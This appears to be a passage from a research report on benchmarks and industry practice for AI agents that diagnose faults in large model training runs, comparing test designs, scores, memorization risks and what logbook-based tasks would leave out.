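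The most reliable check is to use records newer than the model, such as those from Marin's 535-billion-weight run or *K2-Horizon*. Few such records exist, though, and the newest runs have had fewer faults. Developers also keep training models on recent material after the main run, so a model may have seen material from after its stated cut-off date. Each new record also stops being useful as a test once the next generation of models has trained on it.

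There are too few incidents to reliably estimate the effect of memorization by comparing scores on old and new ones. With ten of each and a success rate of about half, chance alone can move the gap by 44 points in either direction. Old and new incidents may also differ in difficulty, so even a larger gap wouldn't prove that the model had remembered anything. To check for this, the evaluator would need a second model whose training ended before either group became public. For the 2022 logbooks, that means a model from 2021 or earlier, and none of those could do the task.

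## How do agents do on the closest existing tests?

The best agents score from about 6% to about 95% on the closest existing tests, and much of that range comes from differences in test design. One test uses problems that delayed OpenAI's own projects, two use old bugs from public distributed systems, and two use faults in machine-learning code. None uses a logbook, but building a test from logbooks involves the same choices about evidence, answer keys and difficulty.

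### Problems that delayed OpenAI's projects

Of the five tests, OpenAI-Proof Q&A is the closest in subject to a logbook. It has 20 research and engineering problems from inside OpenAI, including unexpected drops in performance, strange training metrics and subtle coding mistakes. Each problem delayed a major project by at least a day and took an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. Some influenced the outcome of large training runs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety tests on that model.

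The agent gets a container (a sealed-off computing environment) with the code and the files that the original runs produced, and has to explain what went wrong. The score is the percentage of individual attempts that succeed. The highest score OpenAI reports is 5.8%, for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two other models tested scored no higher, and were presumably the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI compares with GPT-5.3-Codex elsewhere in the card. With 20 problems, a single pass could only give a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI probably averaged several passes. Seven successes in 120 attempts, for example, would give 5.8%.

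There is no score for a more recent model. OpenAI dropped the test before it released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the reason: on review, some of the problems "were not solvable under test conditions". SWE-bench Verified had a similar defect. If a share $u$ of the problems had no reachable answer, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on the others would be

$$\frac{5.8\%}{1-u},$$

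which is 11.6% if half the problems were unsolvable and 23% if three quarters were. Even a generous correction leaves the score low, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell which correction is right.

OpenAI has an easier test drawn from its private history, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation. It uses 41 real bugs from research experiments that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. It also includes six tasks in which the agent has to rediscover misbehaving models or badly built training environments without a hint about what to look for. GPT-5.5 had a median score of 50.5%, not significantly better than GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 out of 41.

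The apparent improvement is large, but OpenAI may have calculated the two figures differently, because 50.5% of 41 bugs isn't a whole number. With only 41 bugs, Astra's score also has a 95% interval of about ±13 points. In a separate analysis of the GPT-5.5 results, OpenAI counted any help that would have unblocked the researcher as a pass, including a partial explanation. Even by that lenient standard, the model was less reliable on problems that had taken people longer.

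GPT-5.5 scored about half the marks on one set of OpenAI's own problems and at most 6% on another. The most likely reasons for the gap are that a bug that takes one researcher an afternoon is much easier than one that stalls a team, and that some of the harder problems could not be solved.

### Old bugs in public distributed systems

DistDebug-Bench, a template for the Spoonbill task, gives the agent a bug report, any logs or error traces that came with it, and the code as it stood before the fix. The agent has to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. For each case, three people independently marked the faulty blocks by studying the historical fix, then agreed on one answer. The median block is four lines long, in systems that can have millions of lines.

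Jiang, Liu and colleagues ran 13 models with the same simple agent program. Their main measure is block coverage, the share of the marked blocks that the agent's answer reaches:

| Model | Marked blocks found | Named blocks that were right | Blocks named per diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 46.0% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.8% | 49.0% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 37.3% | 3.6 |
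| GPT-5.4 | 66.6% | 41.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.0% | 49.2% | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.8% | 54.5% | 1.4 |
| o4-mini | 42.1% | 37.3% | 1.8 |

The top three are too close to separate, since Astra's interval runs from 65.7% to 79.3%. Coverage also does not penalize extra guesses. Incidents have 1.8 faulty blocks on average and Astra named 3.3, so more than half of the blocks it named were wrong. A programmer can rule out a wrong block by reading it, but on a training run, checking each wrong lead might take hours of machine time.

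Scores depend heavily on how much information the bug report contains. When the report included the faulty function's name but no error trace from the system's own code, Astra found 94.8% of the blocks. On the 42 reports with neither a function name nor a trace, it found 65.6%. Those 42 are the better guide to training incidents, because a rising loss curve doesn't show which function is faulty.

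One bug in ZooKeeper, a program that helps groups of servers coordinate, shows how an agent's early choice of how to search a log can decide the result. Every agent read the same log early on. Those that searched it for the word "Exception" found the error that mattered. Others looked at particular lines or searched for entries about how the servers elect a leader, and based their diagnoses on harmless, temporary errors.

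Jiang, Liu and colleagues call this tunnel vision and argue that agents rarely revise their first idea. They found that the final diagnosis lay outside the first two source files the agent opened in only 26 of 124 runs. But this happened in 17 of the 44 failed runs (39%), compared with nine of the 80 successful ones (11%). That suggests a slightly different problem, in which agents that start in the wrong place often look elsewhere but seldom find the right place.

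*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can repair bugs, rather than explain them. Its 60 bugs come from 13 distributed systems. The agent gets the faulty code and a description of the symptom, and edits the code until it thinks the bug is gone. A hidden program then tries to reproduce the failure and passes or fails the repair. Any repair that works is accepted, including one the original programmers didn't think of.

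The most useful part of the experiment is that each model attempted each bug twice, once with only the symptom and once with a little debugging context as well. The context was one to three short files, typically about 320 tokens in total, containing things like log extracts, error traces and notes on suspicious code. On the 31 hardest bugs, which require reasoning about several machines or about the order of events, the results were:

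| Model | Symptom only | With debugging context |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45.2% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 67.7% |
| GLM 4.7 | 9.7% | 48.4% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 6.5% | 29.0% |
| Average of all ten models | 31.0% | 50.0% |

All ten models improved. On the 14 easiest bugs, which involve a single process, the average rose only from 67.9% to 77.1%. Stronger models have come out since the experiment, so current ones would probably score higher.

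GLM 4.7 with a few hundred words of context did nearly as well as Opus 4.6 without it, so the added evidence helped almost as much as switching from a weak model to a strong one. Opus 4.6 wrote all the context files, under a rule against including the fix or pointing to it directly. Even so, one published example explains how the code that restores a saved state passes the same index number to every operation, which reads a lot like a diagnosis. The 19-point gain therefore comes partly from narrowing the search beforehand. Anyone who assembles a case file from a logbook will also narrow the search to some extent, and two careful people could produce files of quite different difficulty from the same incident.

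Accurate evidence can also mislead an agent. In one case, from a database called Kvrocks, the context included the correct information that disk use on the main server had grown past a test's limit of 512 MB. Kvrocks also has a storage setting with a default of 512 MB, and Opus 4.6 followed this match, using 45 of its 205 steps to read the storage code. The fault was in a different part of the program, where the process that copies data to another server had got stuck. Across all ten models, the context turned 72 failures into passes and 13 passes into failures.

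### Faults in machine-learning code

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent insert bugs into the data-loading, model-building, training or evaluation code of working machine-learning projects. An insertion counted only if the program crashed or its score fell by more than three standard deviations of its normal variation between runs (or by 10%, if that variation had not been measured). A separate step then removed changes until the score recovered, and applied each change alone to the clean project to find which ones caused the failure. Almost no incident in a public logbook has such strong evidence for its cause.

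The main test uses 22 projects based on Kaggle data-science competitions at four levels of difficulty. The solving agent has a GPU and a shell and can rerun the training, but it doesn't get the clean code or a description of any bug. A repair counts as full only if the agent brings the score back to at least 99% of the original, keeps the affected modules in use, and, as judged by a language model, fixes every verified bug instead of working around it.

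| Model | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | 23–60 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.5% | 31.8% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 90.9% | 27.3% | 31.8% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 77.3% | 18.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on other BuggyMLE tasks | 72.7% | 22.7% | 18.2% | 0% |

Part of this fall is simple arithmetic. If an agent has the same chance $p$ of fixing each bug, independently of the others, it completes a task with $n$ bugs with probability $p^n$. Opus 5.5's results then imply

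$$p\approx0.318^{1/5}\approx0.80\quad\text{and}\quad p\approx0.136^{1/10}\approx0.82$$

for five and ten bugs. Its skill at fixing any one bug probably changed very little between those two levels, and the demand for all of them at once did most of the damage. Logbook incidents can also have more than one cause, as BigScience's 104B model probably did, so an evaluator who insists on the full list would report much lower scores than one who gives credit for each.

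A repaired program's final score is a poor indicator of whether its bugs are gone. On the ten-bug projects, Wu and colleagues found that Opus 5.5 recovered 92.2% of the original score on average but fully repaired only three of the 22 projects. On the one-bug projects, its repaired programs ranked higher on the Kaggle leaderboards than the clean projects had (the 57th percentile on average, against the 49th), so it must have improved some of the code beyond repairing it. An agent can evidently make up for a fault by improving something else. Likewise, the loss of a large training run could return to its old path while a fault remained.

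Individually, the inserted bugs seem fairly realistic. An expert judged 27 of 30 plausible in real projects, and the agents had the most trouble fixing the bugs that a language model had rated most realistic. But the agent that inserted the bugs also wrote comments to justify its changes, and a project with 50 deliberate faults isn't much like the ones engineers inherit. The projects are also small enough to rerun many times.

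SilentTrain Bench uses real faults that raise no error. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model build it to study whether agents can write good benchmarks. The material came from a published collection of silent training errors and from the change histories of public software such as PyTorch, DeepSpeed and nanoGPT. The agent under test gets code that runs but performs worse than it should, and is scored on whether its patch restores the performance. Each of the ten tasks allows four processor cores and up to 24 hours.

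Muse Spark scored above 92 out of 100 on the first five versions of its own benchmark, possibly in part because some faults were too familiar. A reviewing model flagged two tasks as textbook mistakes that the solvers had probably memorised, such as forgetting to clear old gradients before each step.

The researchers then continued in two ways. In one, the agent kept revising the benchmark alone. In the other, a person gave it three instructions: set jobs that take several hours, use complete files from the original software instead of excerpts, and grade by testing how the repaired code behaves. The final scores were:

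| Model solving the tasks | Built without a person's guidance | Built with it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1 | 64.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 85.6 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 83.8 | 48.8 |

The difference of 24 to 35 points came from how the test was built, since the models, sources and skill tested were the same. Each figure is also the score on the version Li and colleagues selected, which was the hardest for Muse Spark among those that passed a quality review. Muse Spark would therefore probably score a little higher on new tasks of the same kind. The sample is also very small, with ten tasks and one attempt at each.

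### How the tests compare

| Test | Realism | Certainty of the answer | Cost of an attempt | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Real problems, some from large training runs | OpenAI's teams solved each one, but some were unsolvable in the test | Needs the original code and run files | None |
| DistDebug-Bench | Real failures, but no training runs | High, from the historical fix and three annotators | About 130,000 tokens for Astra, 2.8 million for Kimi K2.6 | Tasks, agent traces and leaderboard |
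| DDBench | Real failures reproduced in one container | High for the repair, which a program checks | About $2.30 for Opus 4.6, or $1.05 with the context | Tasks and test software |
| BuggyMLE | Artificial bugs in small real projects | Very high, since each bug's effect was measured alone | A GPU container and repeated training | Based on public competitions |
| SilentTrain Bench | Real bugs in small reproductions | Fairly high, from restored performance | Up to 24 hours on four processor cores | Based on public code |
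| Tasks from logbooks | Real incidents on full-size runs | Mostly low for causes, better for actions | Reading a case file | Public, so models may know the answers |

In these tests, the more realistic the failure, the harder it is to be sure of its cause. BuggyMLE can be sure because it planted the fault and could run the project again, which nobody can do with a 175-billion-weight run. OpenAI had the most realistic material and presumably the best access to the people who had solved the problems, but after several model launches it found that some of its questions had no fair answer. A team working from the OPT or BLOOM notes would have the same problem with less information, because it can't ask to see another file.

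Logbook tasks would most resemble OpenAI-Proof Q&A in subject and DistDebug-Bench in how they are built. They would be cheaper to run than any of the five tests, at least if the agent only reads. Their main advantage over OpenAI's test is that outsiders could inspect the questions and dispute the answers. DistDebug-Bench shares this advantage, and its 120 incidents have much more certain answers, so a logbook test is worth building only for what is particular to training.

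### Why scores don't carry over

A score of 70% means something different on each test. On DistDebug-Bench, an agent can get it by finding some of the faulty code in every incident, even if it also names a lot of correct code. On DDBench, it would need to fix 70% of the bugs. On BuggyMLE's ten-bug projects, no model has scored close to 70%, although Opus 5.5's repaired programs reached 92% of the original score on average.

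An accurate diagnosis helps an agent repair a bug but doesn't guarantee a repair, so success at one task can't stand in for success at the other. In a small trial with six bugs, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave diagnoses to an agent that wrote the fixes. The agent edited the faulty block in 50% of attempts when the diagnosis was accurate, 11% when it had no diagnosis, and none when the diagnosis was poor.

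The builders' choices also affect how hard a test is, intentionally or not. OpenAI picked problems that had stumped a team for a day. Jiang, Liu and colleagues left out most bugs whose fix changed more than 100 lines, because the answer would have been unclear, and those bugs may well be harder. SilentTrain Bench kept whichever acceptable version its solvers found hardest. Scores also depend on the program that runs the agent. GPT-5.2-Codex found 59.5% of the faulty blocks with one program and 49.9% with another, a gap slightly larger than the one between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra.

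The evidence is mixed on whether the ranking of models carries over from one test to another better than their scores do. GPT-5.3-Codex came top of its group on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, though with only 20 very hard problems its lead could be luck, and it trailed both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on DistDebug-Bench. Yan and colleagues found that six models scoring within seven points of one another on SWE-bench Verified were spread over 42 points on DDBench's hardest bugs. The trained 9-billion-weight model in the BuggyMLE study had practised on thousands of bugs from the same generator as the test. It did slightly better than Claude Opus 5.5 on the ten-bug projects but fixed only a third of the ordinary software problems in SWE-bench Lite.

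Nobody has run many models on several of these tests under the same conditions, which a proper comparison would require. The only model tested on both DistDebug-Bench and DDBench is GPT-5.4, which ran at a medium reasoning setting on the first and a high one on the second.

Wu and colleagues offer one way to predict a score without running the test, an index of difficulty based on the size of a code project, the links between its files and the size of the repair. Across eight public coding benchmarks, the index accounted for 95% of the variation in the average score. When they left out each benchmark and predicted it from the other seven, the prediction was off by about five points on average. Eight benchmarks are few for a formula with four fitted parameters, but the error is smaller than it might have been. The size of the repair had the most influence. Most logbook incidents involve no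 repair to the code, only a lower learning rate, a replaced server or an earlier checkpoint, so the index can't predict how agents would do on them.

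## What would tasks built from logbooks leave out?

A task built from a logbook starts after someone has noticed a fault and collected the evidence, so it leaves out noticing the problem and deciding what to measure, both hard parts of an engineer's job. It also leaves out the pressure of a live run, coordination with other teams, and many faults specific to newer hardware and models. Several companies now use agents for parts of the engineer's job, and their accounts help show how much a logbook test would miss.

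### Evidence that nobody recorded

A case file can hold only what somebody recorded at the time, whereas the agent that operates Plumbline at Amazon collects more evidence as it needs it. The agent starts from the files that a failed job wrote on every GPU. Wen and colleagues describe how each quick test narrows the failure, from the whole run to one GPU and one phase of the step, then to a component, an operation and finally a line of code. Of the 61 diagnoses, 50 reached the code.

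The out-of-memory error that Plumbline traced in half a node-hour shows how much depends on the extra records. Every GPU in the last stage of the model had requested hundreds of gigabytes at once, but no log line named the operation responsible. In the code, the agent found a step whose memory use in bytes is

$$(bL)\times(b\,n_{kv})\times512\times2$$

for $b$ texts of $L$ tokens, each with $n_{kv}$ stored entries. If $n_{kv}$ is about equal to $L$, four texts of 4,914 tokens need roughly 400 GB. After rounding, the formula matched all 16 requests in the logs exactly. A busy engineer could easily have written "out of memory, shortened the texts" in a logbook. An agent reading that entry might guess the right kind of cause, but it would have no numbers to check the guess against.

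Sometimes the written log is wrong. *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026) describes an agent that works with AMD's open-source training tools. It reads logs and code, and queries a database of measurements from the GPUs, the network and the operating system. In one case, a job on 24 servers failed at step 71 with a message that tasks 8 and 10 had crashed. But task 8 had logged the end of step 71 and then its own shutdown, which a crashed program can't do. The machines running both tasks had also drawn about 900 watts throughout the 15 minutes they were supposedly down, the same as a healthy neighbour. The fault was in the mechanism that checks whether machines are running. An engineer without the power readings would probably have replaced two good servers and logged them as the cause.

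In another case, a job that resumed from a checkpoint ran 1% slower than an identical job that started fresh. GPU load, power, network errors and disk use all matched. The only difference was the number of program threads ready to run on each server, about 35 in the resumed job and 18 in the fresh one. Loading the checkpoint had left threads behind, and two patches closed most of the gap. Most monitoring systems don't collect this thread count, so nobody could have found the cause from a logbook.

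Meta's engineers use an agent for hangs that end in a watchdog timeout. According to Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026), in *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, the watchdog fires where the job got stuck, which may be far from where it went wrong. Their agent works in five steps:

1. Group the GPUs by the last exchange each one reached. In their example, most are waiting at exchange 812, a few are still at 811, and one has stopped scheduling exchanges altogether.
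2. Work backwards to the earliest point where the groups disagree.
3. Read the code at that point and look for a condition that can differ between GPUs, such as an error that only one of them handles by skipping the rest of the step.
4. Suggest two or three small probes, such as a log line just before each exchange with a fingerprint of the data's type and shape.
5. Hand the result to an engineer, who checks the cause and writes the fix.

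Liu and colleagues attribute almost all such timeouts to GPUs that issue mismatched operations. Meta's table for Llama 3 lists all seven of its watchdog timeouts as "unknown", so the public record of those incidents stops at the point where Liu and colleagues' workflow starts. They give no success rate for the workflow, and their worked example is a generic scenario, so their account is good evidence of what the job involves but weak evidence of how well agents do it.

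Systems that measure a job while it runs can be very effective. *EROICA* (Guan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.5% success in diagnosing performance problems over a year and a half on about 100,000 GPUs at Alibaba. But a slow machine is easier to diagnose than a rising loss, because it can be compared with thousands of healthy machines doing the same work.

### Faults that nobody noticed

A logbook has no entry for a fault that nobody noticed. Of the 61 problems Plumbline found, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those were in runs that passed its convergence checks, which test whether a run follows its recipe and trains stably to the end. One was in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The code that loaded the weights swapped the rows and columns of a table in each of the 32 experts, and no size check caught it because the table is square. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but then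 fell, and the run passed. An engineer who knew the right starting loss would have seen the problem at once.

In one run, the loss looked normal even though 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values. The program was updating the weights directly in bfloat16, which rounded away small changes. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.000005 to such a weight leaves it unchanged.

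The share of silent faults in long training runs may differ from Plumbline's, which came from deliberate searches. But logbooks must understate the true share, because their entries begin with something a person saw.

A fault in a training run can stay hidden for a long time. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion weights and deliberately reduced the precision of its attention calculation. In the most severe version, the loss began to rise near step 19,000. At step 15,000, the loss and gradient norm were still falling, and the model's score on a test of everyday reasoning was still rising.

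By then the fault was visible in the weight updates. Rounding errors that share a direction add up, while random ones partly cancel. If each of $n$ samples contributes a common error $M$ and a random one of typical size $s$, the total is roughly

$$nM+s\sqrt n.$$

A common error a hundredth the size of the random one therefore overtakes it after about 10,000 samples. As it grows, the updates concentrate in a few directions. The team measured this with the stable rank of the change in weights over 500 steps, which falls when one direction dominates. At step 15,000 it was 51% of the value in a healthy run, while the stable rank of the weights themselves was still 96%. An agent given only the loss and gradient norm up to that step would reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

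The team could recognise the change only by comparing the run with a healthy twin, which a real project doesn't have. The paper's first version, *Mechanism-Driven Monitors for Preemptive Detection of LLM Training Instability* (2026), also lists kinds of failure that its experiments don't cover, such as shifts in the data and damage to the optimizer's state. But long delays also happen in practice. In *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research team describes an instability that it noticed only after about 25,000 steps. The team spent 4, 11 and 14 days diagnosing three stability failures, and the last had also wasted 15 days of training.

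Logbook tasks have a further problem, which is that a case file reveals by its existence that something went wrong. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of faults and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy stretches. On a test in which every file contains a fault, it scores 90%. On a real run where one stretch in 50 contains a fault, the share of its alarms that are genuine is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.1}\approx16\%.$$

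Engineers would soon stop reading its messages.

### Deciding while the machines are idle

Wen and colleagues cite an average of 34.7 hours to diagnose an escalated failure on one production platform. At the OPT team's figure of $2,500 an hour, leaving the machines idle that long would cost about $87,000, so engineers usually act before they know the cause.

A loss spike is a good example. Suppose a rollback would cost $r$ hours of repeated work and would fix the problem, and it takes $w$ hours of waiting to see whether the loss recovers by itself. If the chance of recovery is $p$, waiting costs $(1-p)(w+r)$ hours on average, so it beats an immediate rollback only if

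$$p>\frac{w}{w+r}.$$

With checkpoints three hours apart, as in the BLOOM run, $r$ averages an hour and a half. BigScience found that its 104B model failed to recover more often than not. If $p$ was 40%, waiting was worthwhile only if the team could tell within an hour whether the model would recover. The engineer on shift has to estimate these quantities while the machines are running and cannot try both options. An agent reading the record years later loses no training time by being slow or wrong, and the record shows only the outcome of the choice the team made.

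Software already makes many of the easier decisions. The system in *K2-V2* rolls back and restarts training by rule. At Microsoft, the share of hardware failures that jobs recovered from without human help rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July, and the average recovery time fell from two and a half hours to under ten minutes. People still handle the unusual cases, and ByteDance engineers stopped thousands of jobs by hand, some to deal with loss spikes. Logbooks contain few of these harder decisions.

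This omission matters less for agents that only give advice, which is how most of these companies use them. AMD's agent can't submit or cancel jobs. At Amazon, a person approves the agent's plan and decides on every critical change. *ARGUS* (2026), on a tracing system for clusters of over 10,000 GPUs, reports that agents cut diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes in early trials, but engineers still confirm the root cause. Microsoft goes further. An agent there can identify a faulty machine, and the system then removes it and restarts the job. This is fairly safe to automate because replacing a healthy machine by mistake does little harm.

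### Machines and records that belong to others

Training teams often depend on other people to replace a machine. At Microsoft, operators who spotted a failed server used to file a ticket, and the Azure hardware team then checked the fault by hand, took the server out of use and repaired it. After the two teams connected their systems so that the training platform files the ticket automatically with the diagnostic data attached, the average time to return a server to service fell from 116 hours to 12. An OPT engineer who wrote "Replaced node" may have done a lot of this kind of work that the entry doesn't mention.

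Evidence is also spread across teams. Liu and colleagues explain that a timeout can involve model code, the training framework, data loading and checkpointing, and no single team owns all of these. The 801-30B team reported the same problem with its own diagnoses. A case file puts all the surviving evidence in one place, so the agent never has to find out who holds the missing piece or persuade them to look. Some of this is a problem of access, though. An agent allowed to read every team's records could skip many of the conversations, and Microsoft's connected ticket system removed the need for others.

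### Older clusters and denser models

OPT and BLOOM trained on A100 GPUs, and every token passed through all of the model's weights. Engineers on current runs would recognise the dead GPUs, hangs and full disks, but they would see much less of the overflow in 16-bit numbers that troubled the OPT team, because bfloat16 mostly prevents it. Newer models use formats with even fewer bits for some weights, which bring their own errors. The five models that Wen and colleagues tested were all mixture-of-experts models, on servers with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs. Of the 61 problems, 28 were in a part specific to the new model, such as an unusual form of attention or a low-precision weight format. The other 33 were not, so older incidents still overlap somewhat with current ones.

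New hardware fails in less familiar ways. Microsoft's engineers trained a 200-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 2,048 chips of a new type. Jobs on more than 1,440 of these chips initially lasted a median of 2.67 hours. Llama 3's training run stopped unexpectedly about as often on roughly ten times as many GPUs, so each new chip failed several times as often as Llama 3's GPUs did. Many of the failures had no clear error code, and the chips' software contained numerical bugs, which made it hard to tell a system fault from a bad training recipe.

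Mixture-of-experts training adds failures that a dense model can't have. On one of AMD's 24-server runs, training speed began to fall around step 450 although every machine was healthy. The penalty for uneven use of the experts jumped at the same step, and Huang and Gu's agent concluded that the router had settled into a pattern that needed more communication. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on timing and on ruling out other causes, and Huang and Gu report no rerun to confirm it.

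The usual measure of balance can also miss a problem. Huang, Wang and colleagues track the entropy of the router's choices,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the weight a token gives to expert $i$. With 128 experts it is at most about 4.85. Suppose every token puts all its weight on a single expert, but different tokens choose different experts. The load is perfectly balanced and $H$ is zero. In their trials, a very high learning rate kept the entropy low even with the balancing penalty on. But healthy models vary too much for one alarm level to suit them all. In a sample of open models, the average ranged from 49% to 94% of the maximum.

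The public records also come mainly from teams with a reason to publish, such as open research projects. Companies that train the largest models mostly release only totals. Vendors' case studies have the opposite bias to logbooks, because they show diagnoses that worked. All five of AMD's case studies describe successes, although Huang and Gu acknowledge that several needed repeated analysis and correction.

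### What an evaluator could add, and the price

| Left out | Partial remedy | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure | Release extra records when the agent asks for them, and allow small reruns | Needs a run with full telemetry, and a few GPU-hours per test |
| Unnoticed faults | Plant faults and mix them with healthy stretches | Slow faults need runs of tens of thousands of steps |
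| Live decisions | Replay the incident with a clock that charges for delay | Outcomes are known only for actions the team took |
| Other teams | Have a second model play the cloud provider's support desk | Cheap to run, but an expert has to decide what the desk knows |
| Current hardware and models | Use newer open runs, such as Marin's 535B | Few faults, and later agents may have seen the answers |
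| Unpublished runs | Let companies test agents on their own incidents | Outsiders can't check the questions or the answers |

Providing extra records on request gives the most benefit for the effort. The evaluator can start the agent with the loss curve and a few log lines, then release other measurements one at a time and count the requests. This requires almost nothing except a run that recorded more than its team needed. The agent will sometimes ask for something nobody measured, and the evaluator should then say that no record exists. To be fair, the scoring has to give credit for sensible requests even when there is no record to release.

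Small reruns are affordable too. A half-hour test on one eight-GPU server uses four GPU-hours. Thirty tasks, with three attempts each and five tests per attempt, would use 1,800 GPU-hours, or about $5,400 at the $3 per GPU-hour implied by PostTrainBench's budget. But a single server can't reproduce every fault. BLOOM's early hangs appeared only on 40 or more servers, and Microsoft's worst instability didn't occur in smaller models. To test agents on faults like these, an evaluator has to rely on records or pay for a large run.

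A replay can charge the agent for delay at the original run's rate. At OPT's rate, an agent that reads for 20 minutes before recommending a restart would spend about $830. This would penalise an agent that investigates every crash at length, whereas an untimed test would reward it.

### What a high or a low score would show

A high score on tasks built from logbooks would show that an agent can interpret evidence other people selected and choose the explanation or action that evidence best supports. This ability would be useful to a team that already has good alerts and wants a second opinion. The score would be weak evidence that the agent could watch a run unattended, because the tasks don't require it to notice a fault among healthy data or to collect a missing measurement.

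Even an agent that scores well on diagnosis may understand the failure only partly. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 attempts by agents to diagnose failures in networks of small software services, and compared the agents' reasoning with the verified path of each fault. Agents that named the right place often gave an incomplete account of how the fault had spread, especially of the links between affected services. Scoring only whether the agent names the faulty part would miss this, which is a reason to score the evidence separately, as the Spoonbill task does.

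A low score is harder to interpret. The agent may have reasoned badly, the file may lack the evidence, or the answer key may be wrong. The engineers who try out each task can help tell which. If they solve it from the same file and the agent doesn't, the agent has a real weakness that would also matter on a live run, where it has to read logs and curves too. If the engineers also fail, the low score is due more to the record than to the agent.

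An agent that fails with a fixed file might still succeed with tools. The AMD agent found the leftover threads only because it could query a measurement that few logbooks would contain. The program that runs the model also affects the score. In the failed investigations of the 5,000-attempt study, agents often didn't use decisive evidence. The researchers built a tool to correct recurring mistakes of this kind, and it raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in each of the 14 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark they tested. An evaluator should therefore try more than one agent program before blaming a low score on the model.
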